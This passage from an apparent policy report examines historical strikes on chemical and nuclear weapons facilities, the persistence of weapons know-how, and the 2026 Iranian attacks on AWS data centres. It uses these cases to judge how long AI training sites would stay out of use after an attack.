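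| Main production equipment | 553 pieces | About 150 pieces | 405 pieces | None |

Most of the remaining empty munitions were shells that Iraq converted to ordinary use.

The war destroyed about a fifth of the filled munitions and none of the agent in bulk storage. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of 690 tonnes of agent, including 279 tonnes inside munitions. If the munitions lost in the war held as much agent on average as those destroyed under inspection, the war destroyed about 70 tonnes. The true figure is probably lower, because most of those lost in the war were small rockets.

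Ground troops also destroyed some of the chemical weapons lost in the war. In March 1991, after the fighting had stopped, American soldiers blew up a captured depot at Khamisiyah without knowing that some of its rockets contained sarin. The Pentagon later estimated that about 100,000 American troops might have breathed traces of the gas.

Bombing was more effective against the factories. Iraq said it had lost most of its chemical weapons plants to bombing. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that produced the Duelfer Report, judged that the war had "crippled" the programme. But nearly three-quarters of the main production equipment survived, including all 100 pieces from a workshop that made bomb casings. Without inspectors, Iraq would have kept this equipment and more than 400 tonnes of agent.

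Bombing also made the weapons harder to count. UNSCOM had high confidence in its figures for weapons Iraq handed over, but less for weapons lost in the war. At one depot, bombs had destroyed the hangars so thoroughly that inspectors could not count the remains of 36,500 empty rockets. UNSCOM had the least confidence in the figures for weapons Iraq claimed to have destroyed in secret. Iraq admitted only in March 1992 that it had kept some weapons back, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), and said it had destroyed them the previous summer. The Iraq Survey Group eventually concluded that Iraq's account was largely true and found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production.

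Supervised destruction was slow. *Chemical warfare agents destroyed* (1994) reports that the destruction of the declared and recovered agents was nearly complete by March 1994, three years after the war. Like the nuclear inspections, supervised destruction depended on Iraq's military defeat and on sanctions.

### Syria's declared and hidden weapons

In Syria, supervised removal came before any strikes. On 21 August 2013, sarin-filled rockets killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid them (AP, 2026).

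Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The last of them left the country by ship in June 2014, during its civil war. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, has verified that everything removed and all 27 declared production facilities were destroyed.

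But Assad had not declared everything. In April 2017 his air force killed dozens of people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the base it said the attack came from. President Trump's national security adviser said planners had avoided a place where they thought Syria stored sarin, because hitting it could endanger civilians. The same risk may keep other attackers from bombing the stockpile they most want to destroy.

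The 2017 strike did not end the use of chemical weapons. A year later, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites they linked to the programme. An American general said this had set the programme back by years but acknowledged that parts of it remained. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the sites, the Barzah research centre, five months earlier and found no violations of the convention. They may have missed something, but no public accounting shows how much chemical agent or how many weapons the missiles destroyed.

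The strikes may have done more to deter Assad than to disarm him. OPCW investigators have not attributed any later chemical attack to his forces, although the United States alleged one in May 2019. But Assad had retaken the last rebel areas around Damascus by mid-2018 and had less military reason to use gas.

In June 2021 Israeli missiles hit a former production site that was the subject of an open OPCW inquiry, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). Syria then said the attack had destroyed two chlorine cylinders that were evidence from Douma. Inspectors had last seen the cylinders some 60 kilometres away and had told Syria not to move them. The strike gave Assad's government an explanation for the missing evidence, and the OPCW could not easily check it.

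Assad fled Syria in December 2024. Over the next few days Israel bombed hundreds of military targets, including suspected chemical weapons sites, because it feared that extremists would seize any weapons there. This was a better reason for bombing than most, since the government had collapsed and nobody could guarantee that the sites were secure. The head of the OPCW warned that the strikes could spread contamination and destroy evidence.

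### What inspectors found after Assad

The new government let inspectors in, and they began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 locations may have been involved in chemical weapons work, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. By May 2026 inspectors had visited just over 20 of these additional sites and found traces of chemical agents in buried barrels. They had resolved only seven of 26 outstanding questions about Syria's original declaration. The other 19 concerned potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

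That month inspectors found undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026). They were the same types that Assad's forces used in 2013 and 2017. *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Syria also declared another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs under OPCW supervision. Defence24 notes that these bombs were empty.

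The search continued into late 2026. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that a team found suspected production or weapons equipment in early November. By then Syria had given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents and let it interview people who had worked on the programme, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

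The weapons found in May 2026 had survived both the supervised removal of 2013–14 and the strikes that followed. The removal missed what Assad hid, but it took away about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, far more than the strikes are known to have destroyed. Most of the later discoveries came after a change of government gave inspectors access to sites, records and witnesses.

Leaving suspected sites standing also has risks. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo after someone reported them to the OPCW, and Syria's new government opened an investigation. But Syria says Israeli attacks have interfered with its searches. Defence24 notes that nobody has independently confirmed the extent of this interference, but argues that a strike can destroy the documents and equipment inspectors need to work out what a site was for.

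### Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed a factory in Khartoum, Sudan, that probably had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The strike on the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory killed one person. It came less than two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. American officials said the factory was involved in making the nerve agent VX and had links to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden.

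The officials' main physical evidence was a soil sample an agent had collected near the factory. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX, and the officials said they knew of no commercial use for EMPTA. They also pointed to contacts between Sudan and Iraqi weapons scientists, and to bin Laden's business interests in Sudan, where he had lived until 1996.

Much of the case soon looked doubtful. Officials had said the factory sold no medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers. They had not known that Salah Idris, a Saudi businessman born in Sudan, had bought it a few months earlier. The US Treasury froze his money and released it in 1999 after he sued. A chemist working for Idris found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins. Those samples came from an interested party, but the American case rested on a single sample, which could have been contaminated or misidentified.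 The US government also resisted Sudan's request for a UN investigation.

William Cohen, who was defence secretary when the strike took place, told the 9/11 Commission in 2004 that he still thought it was justified. He argued that officials would have had no excuse if they had ignored the evidence and terrorists had later used nerve gas. That is a serious argument for acting under uncertainty, but it does not strengthen the evidence from the soil sample. No independent evidence has since confirmed that the factory made or stored chemical weapons.

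The strike also deprived a poor country of an important source of medicine. A former German ambassador to Sudan guessed that tens of thousands of people died as a result, but nobody has made a reliable count. The 9/11 Commission thought the dispute over the evidence, among other things, probably affected later American decisions about using force against bin Laden.

### Rabta

American intelligence was right about the purpose of a similar plant in Libya. In the late 1980s the United States accused Libya of building a chemical weapons factory at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, and said publicly that it might attack it. Libya said the plant made medicines. West Germany at first doubted the accusation, but its prosecutors later won a conviction against the head of a German company that had helped build the plant.

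In March 1990 Libya reported a serious fire at Rabta and suggested that foreign saboteurs had started it. American officials initially thought the plant was heavily damaged. Satellite images later showed little sign of such damage, and American analysts came to suspect that Libya had staged the fire, perhaps by burning tyres and painting scorch marks on the buildings. If so, Libya may have been trying to make an attack seem unnecessary.

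Libya also began a second plant, underground at Tarhuna, which the United States threatened in 1996 but never attacked. When Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent made at Rabta. Inspectors then watched Libya crush more than 3,500 empty bombs. The OPCW later let Libya convert the Rabta plant, which might have been bombed in 1989, to civilian drug production.

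### Why chemical plants are hard to judge and cheap to replace

Factories making medicines, pesticides or chemical weapons can use the same kinds of tanks, pumps and reaction vessels, and some of the same ingredients. Satellite images may show guards or unusual safety equipment, but a legitimate factory handling dangerous chemicals might have both. Samples and purchase records are more revealing, but a single sample may not be enough, as at Al-Shifa. Inspectors can take further samples, question staff and check how much of each ingredient a plant has used.

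Because some chemicals and equipment have both civilian and military uses, inspectors can also remove the weapons capacity without destroying everything. UNSCOM released about 200 tonnes of one precursor for civilian use in Iraq and left 18 pieces of chemical equipment in ordinary factories, where inspectors could monitor them. An air strike would have destroyed these along with the rest.

A basic plant is also fairly cheap to replace. Iraq's chemical weapons programme used thousands of tonnes of precursors but only 553 main pieces of production equipment, most of them bought abroad. A country with a chemical industry might find substitutes in its own factories. Sanctions or export controls can make replacing equipment harder, as they did for Iraq, and trained chemists would still have to get the plant working.

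Data centres are at least as hard to judge from outside as chemical plants, because training leaves no chemical trace to distinguish it from serving customers on the same chips. However, a very large data centre is easier to find and costs much more to replace. Al-Shifa was reportedly worth around $30 million, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's $35 billion estimate for a large American AI site. The chemical cases therefore illustrate the risk of bombing the wrong target, but anyone relying on them would underestimate how hard the largest data centres are to replace.

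## Whether weapons know-how survives the loss of facilities

Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in 1981 left Iraq's nuclear scientists alive, and within months some of them were working on a secret weapons programme. Attacks on weapons plants usually spare most of the people who know how to build and run them. Whether those people can start again depends partly on what kind of knowledge they have.

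Explicit knowledge is anything people can put into words, symbols or computer files, so that others can learn it without meeting them. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how, and they teach children by letting them practise. Laboratory and factory work also depends on tacit knowledge, so a trained scientist may fail at an unfamiliar experiment until someone shows them how to do it.

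### The uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to the common view that this is impossible because the physics is in textbooks. They accept that the physics will last, but say that designing and making a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which is lost if the people who have it die without training successors.

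If every country stopped designing and producing nuclear weapons for about two generations, a government that later wanted one would still have the old documents, but it would have to relearn much of the practical work by trial and error. This would be closer to inventing the weapon again than to copying it. The two sociologists do not claim this would be impossible, but they expect it to take enough time and effort that other countries might notice before the government succeeded.

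### How much a design was worth

Their first piece of evidence is that the original bomb was much harder to make than physicists expected. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

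Later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and some had detailed information about the American one, but they still took longer than the Americans had. The table follows the chronology in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the 1995 article.

| Country | Help with design from an earlier programme | Work began | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
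| Soviet Union | A detailed description from a spy | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | None known | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | Some papers left behind by Soviet advisers | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, spied for the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists decided to copy the American bomb from his description because that seemed safer than relying on their own design. When Yuli Khariton, who led the work, requested 70 people for the first weapons laboratory, he was asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. He later said his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

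Britain had both documents and experienced people. In 1944 its planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British had hoped to copy the American bomb but changed the design, partly because their aircraft crews would have to handle it differently.

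Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested weapon design from China but still needed several years to master part of it. An American official remarked that having the instructions does not guarantee success on the first attempt.

These histories are weaker evidence than they look, because every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. That usually took far more money and labour than designing the weapon, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. The countries also differed in wealth and urgency. MacKenzie therefore declines to estimate how many years tacit knowledge adds.

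#### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mainly Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. By then the laboratories had put much of their knowledge into computer programs, some a million lines long. The designers insisted that the programs only approximated reality, and that people learned when to distrust them by working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers left.

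Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to claim that hands-on experience is irreplaceable. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge was important. The laboratories' computer specialists did not claim that the programs were enough either, though they might have been expected to defend them.

#### Evidence on the other side

Despite the difficulties, the first test in each of the later national programmes seems to have worked. The worst early failures happened at Livermore, which opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down but with few experienced designers. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and it had no success until March 1955. Even this case is ambiguous, because Livermore was deliberately trying something new instead of copying Los Alamos.

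Tacit knowledge also seems to have mattered less for the hydrogen bomb. The United States took seven years between its first atomic test and its first thermonuclear one. China took three, the Soviet Union four, Britain five and France eight. Knowing that a hydrogen bomb would work saved the later countries from pursuing ideas that might have failed.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which Livermore asked three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper but were not asked to build anything, so the experiment shows only that inexperienced people can recover the explicit part of the knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi never doubted.

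Buying modern equipment might also make up for missing skill, since machines now do some of what technicians once did by hand. Before 1991, Iraq bought advanced equipment in Europe, America and Japan, collected the published research and obtained useful computer programs, but it still had too few people who could make everything work together.

MacKenzie and Spinardi admit three further limits to their argument. Knowing that a task is possible encourages people to persist. People can bring relevant skills from civilian industries, including nuclear power. A government in a hurry might accept a much cruder weapon than any existing programme has wanted, and so skip some of the learning.

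The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the theory. A lack of tacit knowledge did not stop any of the five countries in the table, but it means a programme needs more time and people, and it can contribute to failure if the programme is poorly managed.

### Biological weapons

*Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2012 article that Ouagrham-Gormley expanded into a book in 2014, concludes that biological weapons are hard to make again after an interruption, even though the organisms multiply by themselves. A programme's success depends heavily on how its managers organise the work, and secrecy makes the work harder to organise because it keeps colleagues from sharing what they know.

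*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses a book that compares the weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that carried out terrorist attacks. The book's author spent two years in Kazakhstan studying what remained of the Soviet programme and interviewed people who had worked on it. The American programme had scientists, money and test sites for almost three decades but did not produce a weapon that suited the armed forces. Soviet scientists worked under rigid plans and sometimes faked results to meet them.

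Her evidence on relocation is the most relevant to attacks on facilities. The Americans and the Soviets had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams, even though nobody had destroyed anything and the documents were available. Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area. A forced move could disrupt a programme even more than these planned ones did.

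Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed Ouagrham-Gormley's book, thinks it doesn't explain why the Soviet programme achieved far more than Iraq's. She describes the Soviet programme as organised in almost exactly the wrong way, and says Iraq used a similar model. Hymans suggests that the Soviet programme was so large and fragmented that its scientists could escape some of Moscow's interference, while Iraq's scientists could not escape Saddam Hussein's. He also complains that she never defines success, which makes it hard to tell how much protection these difficulties provide.

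Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, points out that an organisation can be good at creating knowledge but bad at passing it on. A laboratory of brilliant people who train nobody may produce results quickly, then lose the ability to do so when they leave.

### Fogbank

The United States lost some weapons know-how without being attacked. In the 1980s, American workers made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank.

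According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the factory had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, and workers had dismantled the production plant, except for a small pilot facility. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, recognised the problem at the start and planned to spend two years relearning the process in a new plant.

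The new plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems in its final batches of Fogbank. An urgent effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

Less than a third of the $69 million usually cited as the cost of this episode went toward solving the production problems.

| What the money paid for | Cost |
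|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited | $24 million |

GAO blames poor management for much of the delay. Officials had cut funding for the pilot plant and put off work on a substitute because they were confident they could make Fogbank again. Yet their own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". The new plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed.

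The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, goes further and argues that the episode was mismanaged and that there was no shortage of technical expertise. That is hard to reconcile with the auditors' finding that the NNSA had lost the knowledge, though better managers might well have recovered it on time. By May 2009 an official was telling reporters that all the Fogbank problems had been resolved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*.

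So a rich country lost a skill within about twenty years and recovered it in less than ten, with a legal programme, a working pilot plant and no enemy attacking it. A secret programme with fewer specialists might have taken longer to recover it.

### Teams that outlived their buildings

A weapons programme can recover from heavy damage if its staff stay together. In August 1943 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, the German rocket research station on the Baltic coast, aiming partly at the housing of its scientists and engineers. The raid killed the team's leading engine designer and several hundred forced labourers. Most of the senior staff survived, and the Germans moved production into tunnels in central Germany. They began firing V-2 rockets at Paris and London thirteen months after the raid. Estimates of the delay it caused range from a few weeks to several months.

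After the war, the United States took more than a hundred members of the same team to Texas, along with captured rockets and documents. Led by Wernher von Braun, they built American missiles and later the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon. They were still one of the most capable rocket teams in the world, even though they had lost their laboratory and factories.

When Iraq's nuclear scientists switched from reactors to enrichment after 1981, they could still use their general scientific training, but they had little experience with the new method. This may help explain why the programme still had no bomb ten years later.

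After the 1991 Gulf War, many of the same scientists stayed in Iraq. Saddam valued their skills, but inspectors and sanctions kept them from working on weapons. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that their expertise had decayed by the time of the 2003 invasion. This happened because they had stopped practising, without anyone having to harm them.

### The killing of scientists in Iran

Iran's opponents have tried to destroy know-how directly by killing the people who have it. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists in Tehran and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, who became head of the country's atomic energy organisation a few months after he was attacked. In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence services regarded as the leader of Iran's former weapons programme. Iran blamed Israel for all the attacks.

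By its own count, Israel openly killed at least 14 more nuclear scientists and engineers during its June 2025 bombing campaign. Abbasi was among the dead. That brings the total to at least 19 in about fifteen years.

The first killings had no visible effect on enrichment, and Iran's uranium stockpile kept growing. Enrichment is an imperfect measure of the damage, since not all the victims worked on it and the killings might have harmed other kinds of expertise that inspectors don't measure. William Tobey, a former American non-proliferation official, doubted in 2012 that such attacks would stop a programme like Iran's and thought they would make diplomacy and inspections harder.

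Iran's response to Fakhrizadeh's killing supports his second point. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20% and threatening to restrict inspections unless other countries lifted sanctions. Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021 and reduced inspectors' access the next month. The government might eventually have taken these steps without the killing, but it gave the law's supporters a strong argument.

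Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that the 2025 attacks had set Iran's nuclear programme back by years by killing a whole group of its scientists at once. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialised in nuclear proliferation, said the blueprints would survive and the next generation of doctoral students would work out the rest.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's research suggests that Fitzpatrick relies too heavily on blueprints. It also partly supports Zarka's claim, because a group that has worked together has skills that no single member has. By Western accounts, Iran's organised weapons work had ended in 2003, so its veterans were ageing and may have trained few replacements. But Iran had never built a bomb, and its scientists had experience with only part of the task. Nobody outside Iran knows how many of their students and junior colleagues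 remain. No one can measure the delay until Iran tries to make a weapon or opens its records.

#### The legal and ethical objection

Outside an armed conflict, sending agents to kill a scientist in another country violates that country's sovereignty and the victim's right to life. The four killings from 2010 to 2012 and the killing of Fakhrizadeh are very hard to defend under these rules, whatever the victims were working on.

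During an armed conflict a state may attack members of the enemy's armed forces, and some of the Iranian scientists killed in 2025 may have belonged to them. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In its guidance on that rule, the Red Cross classes designing and producing weapons as a general contribution to a war effort rather than direct participation. Some experts it consulted thought there might be an exception for people whose knowledge could decide a war, such as nuclear weapons scientists in the Second World War. Israel's defenders make a similar argument about Iran, although Iran's programme was not about to decide the war under way in June 2025 and, by most accounts, Iran had not decided to build a bomb.

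Killing scientists is also morally worse than destroying their equipment, for reasons beyond the loss of life. Scientists are targeted for what they know, and they cannot surrender that as an owner can surrender a centrifuge. Even those who have left a weapons programme for a university may have no way to become safe. Many scientists have little choice about what their government asks them to do. Several of those killed in 2025 were at home, and relatives and neighbours died with them.

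A government that accepts the killing of foreign researchers also has little ground to complain if its own are killed by another state. The actions permitted by MIRI's draft AI treaties are directed at chips, facilities and computer systems, and do not include killing anyone.

### What decides whether know-how lasts

Know-how is most likely to survive if the team stays together, but teams can break up without violence when their members find better work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid some former Soviet nuclear, biological and chemical weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that poverty would not drive them to sell their skills. Such a programme costs far less than a war, even if it only partly succeeds. According to *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the overall results were poor,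 but the programmes gave some scientists all or most of their income at critical times.

Good records make a dispersed team easier to replace. They would have helped with Fogbank, and Fuchs's description gave Soviet scientists enough confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. Records help most when the reader already has related skills. Computer code is unusual because a copy does the same work as the original, which is one reason AI developers may depend less on memory than bomb makers did.

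The length of the interruption matters too. Nuclear testing stopped for three years from 1958, and MacKenzie reports that even this short break affected the American laboratories. Some senior people left, and younger ones began to trust their computer calculations too much. When testing resumed, one test showed that the calculations had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. The laboratories have since had a much longer break from testing, and Gusterson (2005) describes them training new scientists to look after weapons they cannot test.

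But these breaks weakened particular skills, and the laboratories could still function. The loss of know-how behind the Fogbank problem took more than a decade, as did the loss among Iraq's scientists after 1991. For nuclear weapons as a whole, MacKenzie and Spinardi discuss a loss over two generations. An attack that stops work for a year or two is therefore unlikely to make a surviving team forget much, though it could still do lasting harm if the team scattered in the meantime.

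Even a long interruption may not be enough by itself. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of a larger process in which a country also gives up the materials and institutions that support its weapons and changes how it thinks about them. A government that keeps those institutions and still wants the weapon has a strong reason to train new people.

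Outside help can shorten the process, especially help from people who have done the work before. Syria's reactor at Al Kibar depended on North Korean experience, and Syria is not known to have tried again without it. Pakistan's difficulties show that a design is much less useful without experienced advisers. A programme that can hire from a large civilian industry is harder to cripple than one whose specialists all work in the same building, because some of the people it needs work elsewhere.

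## Data centres under attack, hidden and dispersed

A team that keeps its know-how still needs machines. There was little evidence of how long a large commercial data centre would stay out of use after a military attack until 2026, when Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf provided some.

### What happened in the Gulf

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The next day a drone hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. The building belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents computing to other organisations. Amazon Web Services (2026) reported in its public status log that a second site in the UAE and one in Bahrain also failed within a day. Drones had hit both UAE sites directly, and one had exploded near the Bahrain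 site.

AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. It designed its main file-storage service to survive the loss of any single zone, and the service kept running normally after the first strike. When a second of the UAE's three zones failed, customers had trouble storing or retrieving files and could not rent new machines anywhere in the region. The log's list of failures includes Bedrock and SageMaker, which customers use to run and train AI models. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* also mentions disruption to banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery.

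On 1 March, AWS expected repairs to take several hours. It raised its estimate to at least a day on 2 March and to several months on 30 April. In September it said that it could not restore access to data held only in one of the UAE zones, or to any data held only in Bahrain, where a second zone had failed in April. In mid-November, eight and a half months after the first strike, the log still showed both regions as disrupted. By comparison, AWS fixed an ordinary fault in Tokyo that month in under six hours.

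Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. Amazon urged them to move to other regions and said that many had already done so. But the database company MongoDB told its customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain.

The attacks continued after March. Bahrain's Interior Ministry reported a fire at a company facility after what it called an Iranian attack, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted Amazon. Noon Post's *Billions Under Fire* dates the attack to 1 April. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, published at the US military academy in June, reports that another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. In July the Revolutionary Guard claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*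 (2026). Amazon declined to comment, but Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* reports that satellite images showed extensive damage. By then Amazon's Bahrain region had been out of use for months.

Israel and the United States also struck two data centres in Tehran, one of them linked to the Revolutionary Guard, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Noon Post. None of these attacks was an attempt to stop anyone from training an AI model. Iran said it had hit Amazon in July because the company provides cloud services for American military intelligence, and to retaliate for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power station.

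### How far cloud sites resemble training clusters

Ordinary and AI data centres are both large buildings full of servers that need a great deal of electricity and cooling, and the same companies often own both. But an AI data centre packs more computing power into the same space. The Modern War Institute says an ordinary server rack uses 5 to 15 kilowatts and an AI rack uses over 100. The same damage would therefore probably destroy more computing power at an AI data centre, and the owner would have more trouble replacing it.

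A cloud region also runs thousands of separate jobs that customers can move one at a time, whereas a training run is a single job that may occupy a whole cluster. Its owner can keep a checkpoint elsewhere, just as AWS's customers kept backups, but needs a comparable number of AI chips to resume at the same speed. Even ordinary servers became scarce after the first strike, and within hours AWS warned customers that they might wait longer than usual for machines in the undamaged zones or have to accept a different type.

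Repairs in the Gulf probably took longer than they would after a single strike in an otherwise peaceful country, where work could start sooner. AWS was operating in a war zone, had to protect its staff, and could expect further attacks on anything it rebuilt. AWS did not report in its log how many servers it lost, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the outage came from the damage and how much from wartime conditions.

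### How long an AI site would be out of use

The best-known estimate comes from *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the American government on AI risks. The report claims that one cheap form of sabotage could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more.

| Source | Time out of use | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2 March 2026 | At least a day | Forecast for restoring power and connections |
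| AWS, 30 April 2026 | Several months | Forecast for restoring normal operations |
| AWS log, mid-November 2026 | Over eight months, and not finished | Actual disruption in the Gulf |
| Gladstone AI, 2025 | Six months or more | One undisclosed form of sabotage against an AI site |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues, 2026 | About two years | Building a new American site, from approval to running chips |

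Gladstone AI based its report on interviews, many with unnamed insiders, and on a visit to a data centre. The report leaves out the details readers would need to check the figure. That was responsible, since those details might help a saboteur, but it makes the estimate expert opinion rather than a measurement. The Gulf attacks make a six-month outage seem plausible, but they do not show that a cheap act of sabotage could cause one, because AWS suffered repeated military attacks.

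How long a site is out of use depends mainly on the slowest step in reopening it. Suppose an owner needs four months to repair the building, nine months to obtain chips and two months to get permission to reopen, and can do all three at once. The site is out of use for nine months, and repairing the building twice as fast would not shorten that. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) stresses how much data centres depend on supply chains for physical equipment, so the length of an outage could vary considerably with market conditions at the time of the damage. A developer might also resume work elsewhere before the site reopens, so these figures do not estimate how long an AI project would be delayed.

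### Hardening and reserve capacity

Philip Wray, an executive at the insurer MSIG USA, told Goldman that little can be done to harden data centres against bombs and drones, because they are in effect giant warehouses. The UAE is considering such protection anyway. It had planned a single 26-square-kilometre AI campus with 5 gigawatts of capacity. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, officials now want air defences and blast-resistant concrete, and may put some of the buildings underground or inside mountains.

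Reuters could not find out what these changes would cost or how much time they would add. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned. The first phase, a $30 billion cluster with 1 gigawatt of capacity, is expected to continue with some extra protection.

The main drawback of building underground is delay. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it takes at least three times as long, so a site that would normally take two years would take at least four years longer. The computing power of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months, and at that rate it would grow about a hundredfold in four years. The trend may well slow, and a developer could use ordinary sites in the meantime, but one that put everything underground would probably fall far behind its rivals. Converting an existing mine or bunker, as some data-centre companies have done,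 would avoid some of the digging.

Reserve capacity is quicker to arrange but expensive if it stands idle. A developer that kept $25 billion worth of chips at a spare site, and had to replace them after five years, would lose $5 billion a year on chips it hardly used. That is about 7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A cheaper reserve is the compute that already serves customers. The developer could switch it to training in an emergency, but would lose income and probably some customers.

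Insurance would cover only part of the loss. Goldman reports that premiums for data centres are rising steeply and that some insurers refuse to take on certain risks.

### Spreading a training run over several sites

*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centres out geographically, and the UAE seems to be doing this. Four of Reuters' sources said the campus would now probably become a network of sites across the country. Dispersal is straightforward for ordinary cloud services but harder for training a single model, because the chips have to keep exchanging results.

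In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then average their changes before starting the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, one set of changes amounts to 16 trillion bits. A link carrying a trillion bits a second would take 16 seconds to send them. If the calculation takes 10 seconds, the chips spend most of their time waiting.

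One solution is a faster link between sites, and large developers already use it. Google and OpenAI have said that they trained leading models across more than one data centre. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected new AI sites in two American states, about 1,100 kilometres apart, to work as one system. In a 2025 analysis, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI concluded that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites, on a network thousands of kilometres long. It expected the network to cost little compared with the data centres.

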